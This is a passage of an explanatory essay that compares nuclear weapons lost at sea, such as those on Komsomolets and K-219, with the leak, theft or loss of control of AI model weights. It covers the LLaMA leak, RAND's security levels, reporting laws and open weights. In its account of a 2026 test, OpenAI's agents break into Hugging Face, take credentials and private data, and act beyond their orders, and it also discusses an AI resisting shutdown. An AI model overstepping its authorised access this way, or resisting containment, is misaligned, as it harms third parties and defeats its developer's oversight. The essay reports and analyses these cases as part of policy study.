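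Scientists have found no detectable plutonium from the warheads at Scorpion and Komsomolets, the two wrecks where they have tested for leaks. These weapons are lost to their owners but have done no measurable harm so far. The tests did not cover K-8 or K-219, and the warheads at Komsomolets are still corroding.

### How many warheads are on the seabed?

The usual estimate of the number of nuclear weapons at the bottom of the sea is about 50. The figure comes from Arkin's *Naval accidents, 1945-1988* (1989), the Institute for Policy Studies and Greenpeace study that also exposed the Ticonderoga accident. According to The Vintage News (2018), the New York Times reported the study's total that year as at least 50 warheads and nine reactors. Later writers have mostly repeated the number. Aerospaceweb's *Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* gives "over 50", and FAS gives "dozens". Thaler (2018)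 attempted a new count in *How many nuclear weapons are at the bottom of the sea* and called the result "almost certainly incomplete".

The number of nuclear weapons lost at sea is uncertain. Five complete weapons are well documented: the Ticonderoga's bomb, Scorpion's two torpedoes and Komsomolets's two. The three missiles on K-129 bring the total to eight, and about 30 more weapons on K-219 bring it to about 38. Including four American weapons lost without their cores from 1957 to 1959 would make it about 42, and an unknown number on K-8 could bring it close to 50.

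The figure of 50 is therefore plausible, but well over half of it depends on K-219, whose weapons the IAEA does not list. Any number from eight to about 50 is defensible, depending on how much weight K-219 is given and whether a bomb without a core counts. The IAEA counts accidents rather than warheads, and records seven that led to the confirmed loss of one or more nuclear weapons.

A warhead total is therefore also a poor measure of how often navies lose weapons. According to FAS, the US Navy had 6,191 nuclear weapons at sea in 1975, and a single aircraft carrier could hold about 100. In January 1969 a rocket exploded on the carrier Enterprise near Hawaii, causing fires and further explosions that tore holes in the flight deck. Her captain later said that she could easily have been lost if the fire had reached the deck below. If she had sunk with about 100 nuclear weapons aboard, that one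 accident would have roughly tripled the world total of lost warheads. The number of accidents, which is small, is a better guide for the competence argument about AI.

### Lost weapons and bad records

Outsiders cannot be sure that every listed loss is real. The IAEA's *Inventory of accidents and losses at sea involving radioactive material* (2001) included five unconfirmed Soviet accidents. In one, an unnamed submarine supposedly sank in the northeast Atlantic in April 1970 with a reactor core and four nuclear weapons. This looks very much like K-8, which is listed separately for the same month and the same part of the ocean. Two others were a submarine's supposed loss of nuclear torpedoes in the Bay of Naples in January 1970 and an accident involving a destroyer in the Black Sea in 1974. None of these three is in the 2015 list of confirmed accidents. This could mean that the events never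 happened or only that no government would confirm them.

Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003) called on Russia to declassify information about accidents aboard Soviet submarines, and quoted the journalist Grigory Pasko, who called the navy's denials "simply absurd". Russia's security service had arrested Pasko for treason in 1997 over his work with Japanese journalists, to whom he had given a video of Russian ships dumping nuclear waste. A court acquitted him of treason in 1999 but convicted him of abusing his official position.

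The American record is better, though it has been slow to emerge. The Navy released its files on Thresher, which now exceed 4,000 pages, only after a lawsuit in 2019. Accounts can also remain out of date after information is declassified. FAS wrote that the details of the 1968 Scorpion accident were still classified, although the government had declassified the entry on the submarine in 1993. Outsiders have even disagreed about how many reactors Komsomolets had. Montgomery gave it two in *The Komsomolets Disaster*, an article in a CIA journal, while the Norwegian and Russian studies describe a wreck with one.

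The most alarming claim of this kind came from Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that 84 of Russia's 132 suitcase-sized nuclear bombs were missing. In September he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that Russia could not account for more than 100 of about 250. He said that he had ordered a count while in office but that President Yeltsin dismissed him before it was finished.

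Russian officials rejected the claim inconsistently. Some denied that such bombs had ever existed, while others said that all of Russia's nuclear weapons were under secure control. Alexei Yablokov, a former environmental adviser to Yeltsin, supported part of Lebed's account, telling Congress that the Soviet Union had built portable bombs. That is believable, since the United States had built one that a soldier could carry on his back. But their existence wouldn't prove that any went missing. Lebed's two counts differed, he never produced records to support either, and no missing bomb has surfaced in almost 30 years.

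The most likely explanation is that Lebed mistook a mismatch between an unfinished count and incomplete paperwork for missing weapons, though nobody outside Russia can confirm this. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2002), in *The Sum of All Nuclear Fears*, believed that Russia might have lost weapons but acknowledged that they had no clear evidence. They reported that outside estimates of Russia's stock of smaller, shorter-range weapons ranged from 3,500 to 15,000. That gap is more than 100 times the number Lebed said was missing, so outsiders could not have used their estimates to detect or rule out the loss of 100 bombs.

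## What it means to lose an AI model's weights

Counting is an even weaker safeguard for AI models than it was for Soviet warheads. An inventory can reveal that a bomb is missing, but not that someone has copied a weights file, because the original is still there. The developer would have to learn of the copying from its records of who opened or moved the file, or from the copy turning up elsewhere.

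A developer can lose control of a model in at least four ways, and they differ on the points that matter for the comparison.

| Event | Would the developer know? | Can it get the copies back? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Not necessarily | No, short of seizing every copy | The thief, and anyone the thief passes the file to |
| Accidental leak | Usually, once the file is public | No | Anyone who downloads it |
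| Deliberate open release | Yes | No | Anyone who downloads it, and often the developer |
| Model acting outside its developer's control | Perhaps only days later | There may be none to get back, and the developer can switch off a model on its own computers | Usually nobody |

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online* (The Verge, 2023). Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect, and within about two weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

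*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, LLaMA, and arguably a second. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

Neither set of weights can be retrieved, but it is much harder to show that either did irreversible harm. In June 2023, two American senators wrote to Meta with concerns about fraud and malware. The next month, Meta released LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download, so it probably did not consider the leak a disaster. But LLaMA is very weak by present standards, so its history is a poor guide to what would happen if a model capable of a serious cyberattack leaked.

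Both companies found out because the leakers put the files where everyone could see them. A spy would have no reason to do that.

### Thefts and near misses in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). That is only mildly reassuring, because the thief would keep quiet and the company might not know.

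The closest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). But on November 9 it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). 林 describes the incomplete models as weights.

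It is unclear whether the intruders copied the unfinished models or only had access to them. The models were probably customers' adaptations of open models rather than frontier models, since serving open models is a large part of Fireworks' business. The company blamed a criminal group that was after money. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the attack to a wider trade in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Still, Fireworks took about five weeks to correct its answer of "no sign of access".

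OpenAI had a smaller security incident in May 2026, when attackers compromised a widely used open-source library. Two employees' devices were affected and the attackers took some credentials, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its intellectual property, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*.

Copying can go unnoticed for a long time. In January 2026 an American jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Ding had copied more than a thousand files over about a year, and Google found out only months after the copying ended. The files described hardware and software and did not contain a frontier model's weights, but Google was trying to protect them.

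The best-known incident of 2026 was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's AI agents broke in during a test of their hacking ability. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models. The agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. None of these accounts describes anyone taking model weights from either company.

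In this case, models acted outside their developer's control, but their weights, as far as anyone has reported, stayed where they were. The main intrusion took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

Once OpenAI knew, it could act because the agents depended on its computers. According to OpenAI (2026), it stopped the test runs, deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity, and removed researchers' access to it. Nobody has been able to do the equivalent for LLaMA. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the July case was not a one-off.

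### Knowing where every copy is

The closest nuclear parallel to an unnoticed copy, closer than any bomb on the seabed, is the 2007 flight of six warheads to Louisiana.

On August 29, 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles bound for retirement. All of them should have carried dummy warheads, but six had real ones. Several people had skipped checks that would have caught the mistake. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base the next day, and stood there for hours more before a ground crew discovered the real warheads. Nobody at Minot had reported them missing. A Defense Science Board task force under the retired general Larry Welch (2008) criticised storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, and described a long decline in the Air Force's attention to its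 nuclear work.

This accounting failure was discovered only because six real warheads were in the wrong place, where someone could see them. Copying a model's weights would leave no such evidence at the developer's end.

Weights are also harder to keep track of than bombs. A bomb is one object with a serial number, while a popular model exists in many working copies because each computer that serves its users needs access to one. RAND therefore advises companies to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them.

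The same study, for which the researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, sets out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that it would probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
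| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that companies could not reach level 5 without years of work and help from governments.

The public evidence puts the leading companies at about level 3 at best. The stronger protections that Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) were aimed at most non-state attackers, but not at states or sophisticated insiders. The July incident suggests that OpenAI was below level 3. The agents, in effect insiders with limited access, gained administrator control of a research cluster, and staff had not stopped the tests after a security alert on June 27. A company at level 3 should have contained the agents, though none of this shows that they could have reached a frontier model's weights. OpenAI has since said that it is tightening access to its weights.

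Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, believes that companies can do much better. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he grants that nobody can keep every algorithmic idea secret, because an engineer can carry one out in their head. Weights are easier to protect because a large model takes up terabytes and almost nobody needs to handle the file itself. Both users and researchers can work with a model by sending it requests.

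A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the building. If outgoing traffic could not exceed one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out, which would give someone a fair chance of noticing. Brundage would also require several people to approve any transfer. He points to nuclear weapons and the secret keys behind internet encryption as valuable things that their owners have used while mostly protecting them from theft.

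The record of lost weapons partly supports him, since the only known case of a rival obtaining one is the CIA's recovery of torpedoes from K-129. However, his argument is about what companies could build. He says their current efforts will not stop the most capable states from stealing systems that are coming soon.

### What a company must report

The Navy hid the location of the Ticonderoga's bomb from the public for 23 years, and no law required it to disclose the location. AI companies do have reporting duties, but the American rules have a large gap in their coverage of weights.

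California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying of them, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a company discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model, it would not have to report the copying under this definition unless someone was hurt as a result.

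New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered theft and accidental release of weights even without an injury, if the event showed an increased risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, so it probably has the same gap.

The laws tie the duty to report to irreversible harm, but they should tie it to the irretrievable loss of the weights, because reporting a theft gives others time to prepare before any harm occurs. Even a theft that must be reported may stay out of the news, because California keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

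The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is stricter, in that signatories agree to report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days. But Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If so, the rules could also fail to cover the theft of an unreleased model, even though unreleased models may well be the most valuable to steal.

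### How a bomb differs from a file

When the Georgia bomb sank, the Air Force lost a bomb that nobody else gained. When the CIA raised two of K-129's torpedoes, it didn't increase the number of torpedoes in the world. Copying a model's weights creates another set, and whoever has it can make more, so a loss rate such as one weapon in 12,000 is of little comfort for model weights.

The other large difference is that a bomb cannot act. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", because it cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down. He expects superintelligent AI to be able to do all three. His point applies only to a running system, since a weights file on a disk is as inert as a lost warhead. But people steal weights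 to run them, and the July agents showed that current models can take harmful actions that nobody ordered.

Other differences make lost weights less dangerous than this suggests. A thief needs expensive computers to run a large model at scale, which limits how much the thief can do with it but does not make the theft pointless. RAND reported that GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train, and estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million.

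Stolen weights also go out of date. Closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from the summer of 2026. If that gap holds, a thief gets a model roughly six months before anyone can download a comparable one for free. This limits the commercial and military value of the theft more than the danger. Unlike a warhead, weights don't corrode, so a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so when better models exist.

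Finally, an AI model's capabilities can spread even if its developer has accounted for every copy of the weights. A rival could catch up through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The nearest nuclear equivalent is probably analyzing fallout from another country's test, which gives clues to the bomb's design but doesn't provide a bomb. Brundage thinks people overstate what distillation achieves. He had seen no conclusive proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and R1 was in any case weaker than OpenAI's best model. He expects that attackers will sometimes still want the weights themselves.

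### The case for publishing weights

Unlike losing a warhead, releasing a model's weights can benefit the public, and many AI developers do it deliberately for serious reasons. Users have more control over an open model than a hosted one, because no company can later withdraw it or change the rules. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities.

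The July break-in provided one of the best arguments for openness. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. It proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe, against thresholds that national AI safety institutes would help set. Most major developers would need to take part, because once one company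 publishes a dangerous model, others gain little from locking up an equivalent. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

An Astral Codex Ten essay favors waiting before restricting open models. It predicts that criminals will misuse them, that the first incidents will be fairly small, and that governments will then react quickly and harshly. A ban at that point would stop only future releases, and the models already in circulation would stay there. Waiting could still work if danger grows gradually, because the models that nobody can recall would be only modestly harmful. It fails if the first dangerous release can already cause a catastrophe, which the essay concedes is possible given fast progress and the rarity of bioterrorism. Past nuclear accidents cannot settle whether danger will grow gradually or suddenly, because a bomb's owner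 knew its maximum yield fairly well, while developers often discover what a model can do after they have built it.

### After control is lost

If nobody can recall the copies, the only option left is to limit what they can do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no shared way to recognise a loss-of-control emergency and no clear threshold for declaring one. It recommends agreed warning signs, regular exercises at AI companies, tracking of large computing resources, and protection for employees who raise the alarm. The July incident supports part of this finding. Staff at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant.

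Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. He divides the first group into accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, and cases where an AI deliberately resists. For accidents, he recommends automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. Against a hostile AI, he proposes escalating steps that begin with closer monitoring and could end with shutting down power grids. Responders would first contain the system by denying it computers, networks and electricity, and would restore those services only after removing the threat. No response can be planned for the impossible cases, so he recommends strengthening infrastructure in advance to make control recoverable, though still extremely costly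 to regain, in as many of them as possible.

As with the Georgia bomb and K-129, whether undoing the loss was impossible or only very difficult would depend partly on what someone was willing to sacrifice, but with AI the sacrifice is of a different kind. The Air Force could leave its bomb in the mud, whereas cutting the power to a rogue system could endanger people who depend on the same grid.

These proposals are still largely untested, and they fit a runaway system better than a stolen one. If a foreign government were running copied weights in its own data centres, cutting off access to those computers would mean interfering with another country's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containment may require either international coordination or violating another state's sovereignty, but his framework does not cover the geopolitics.
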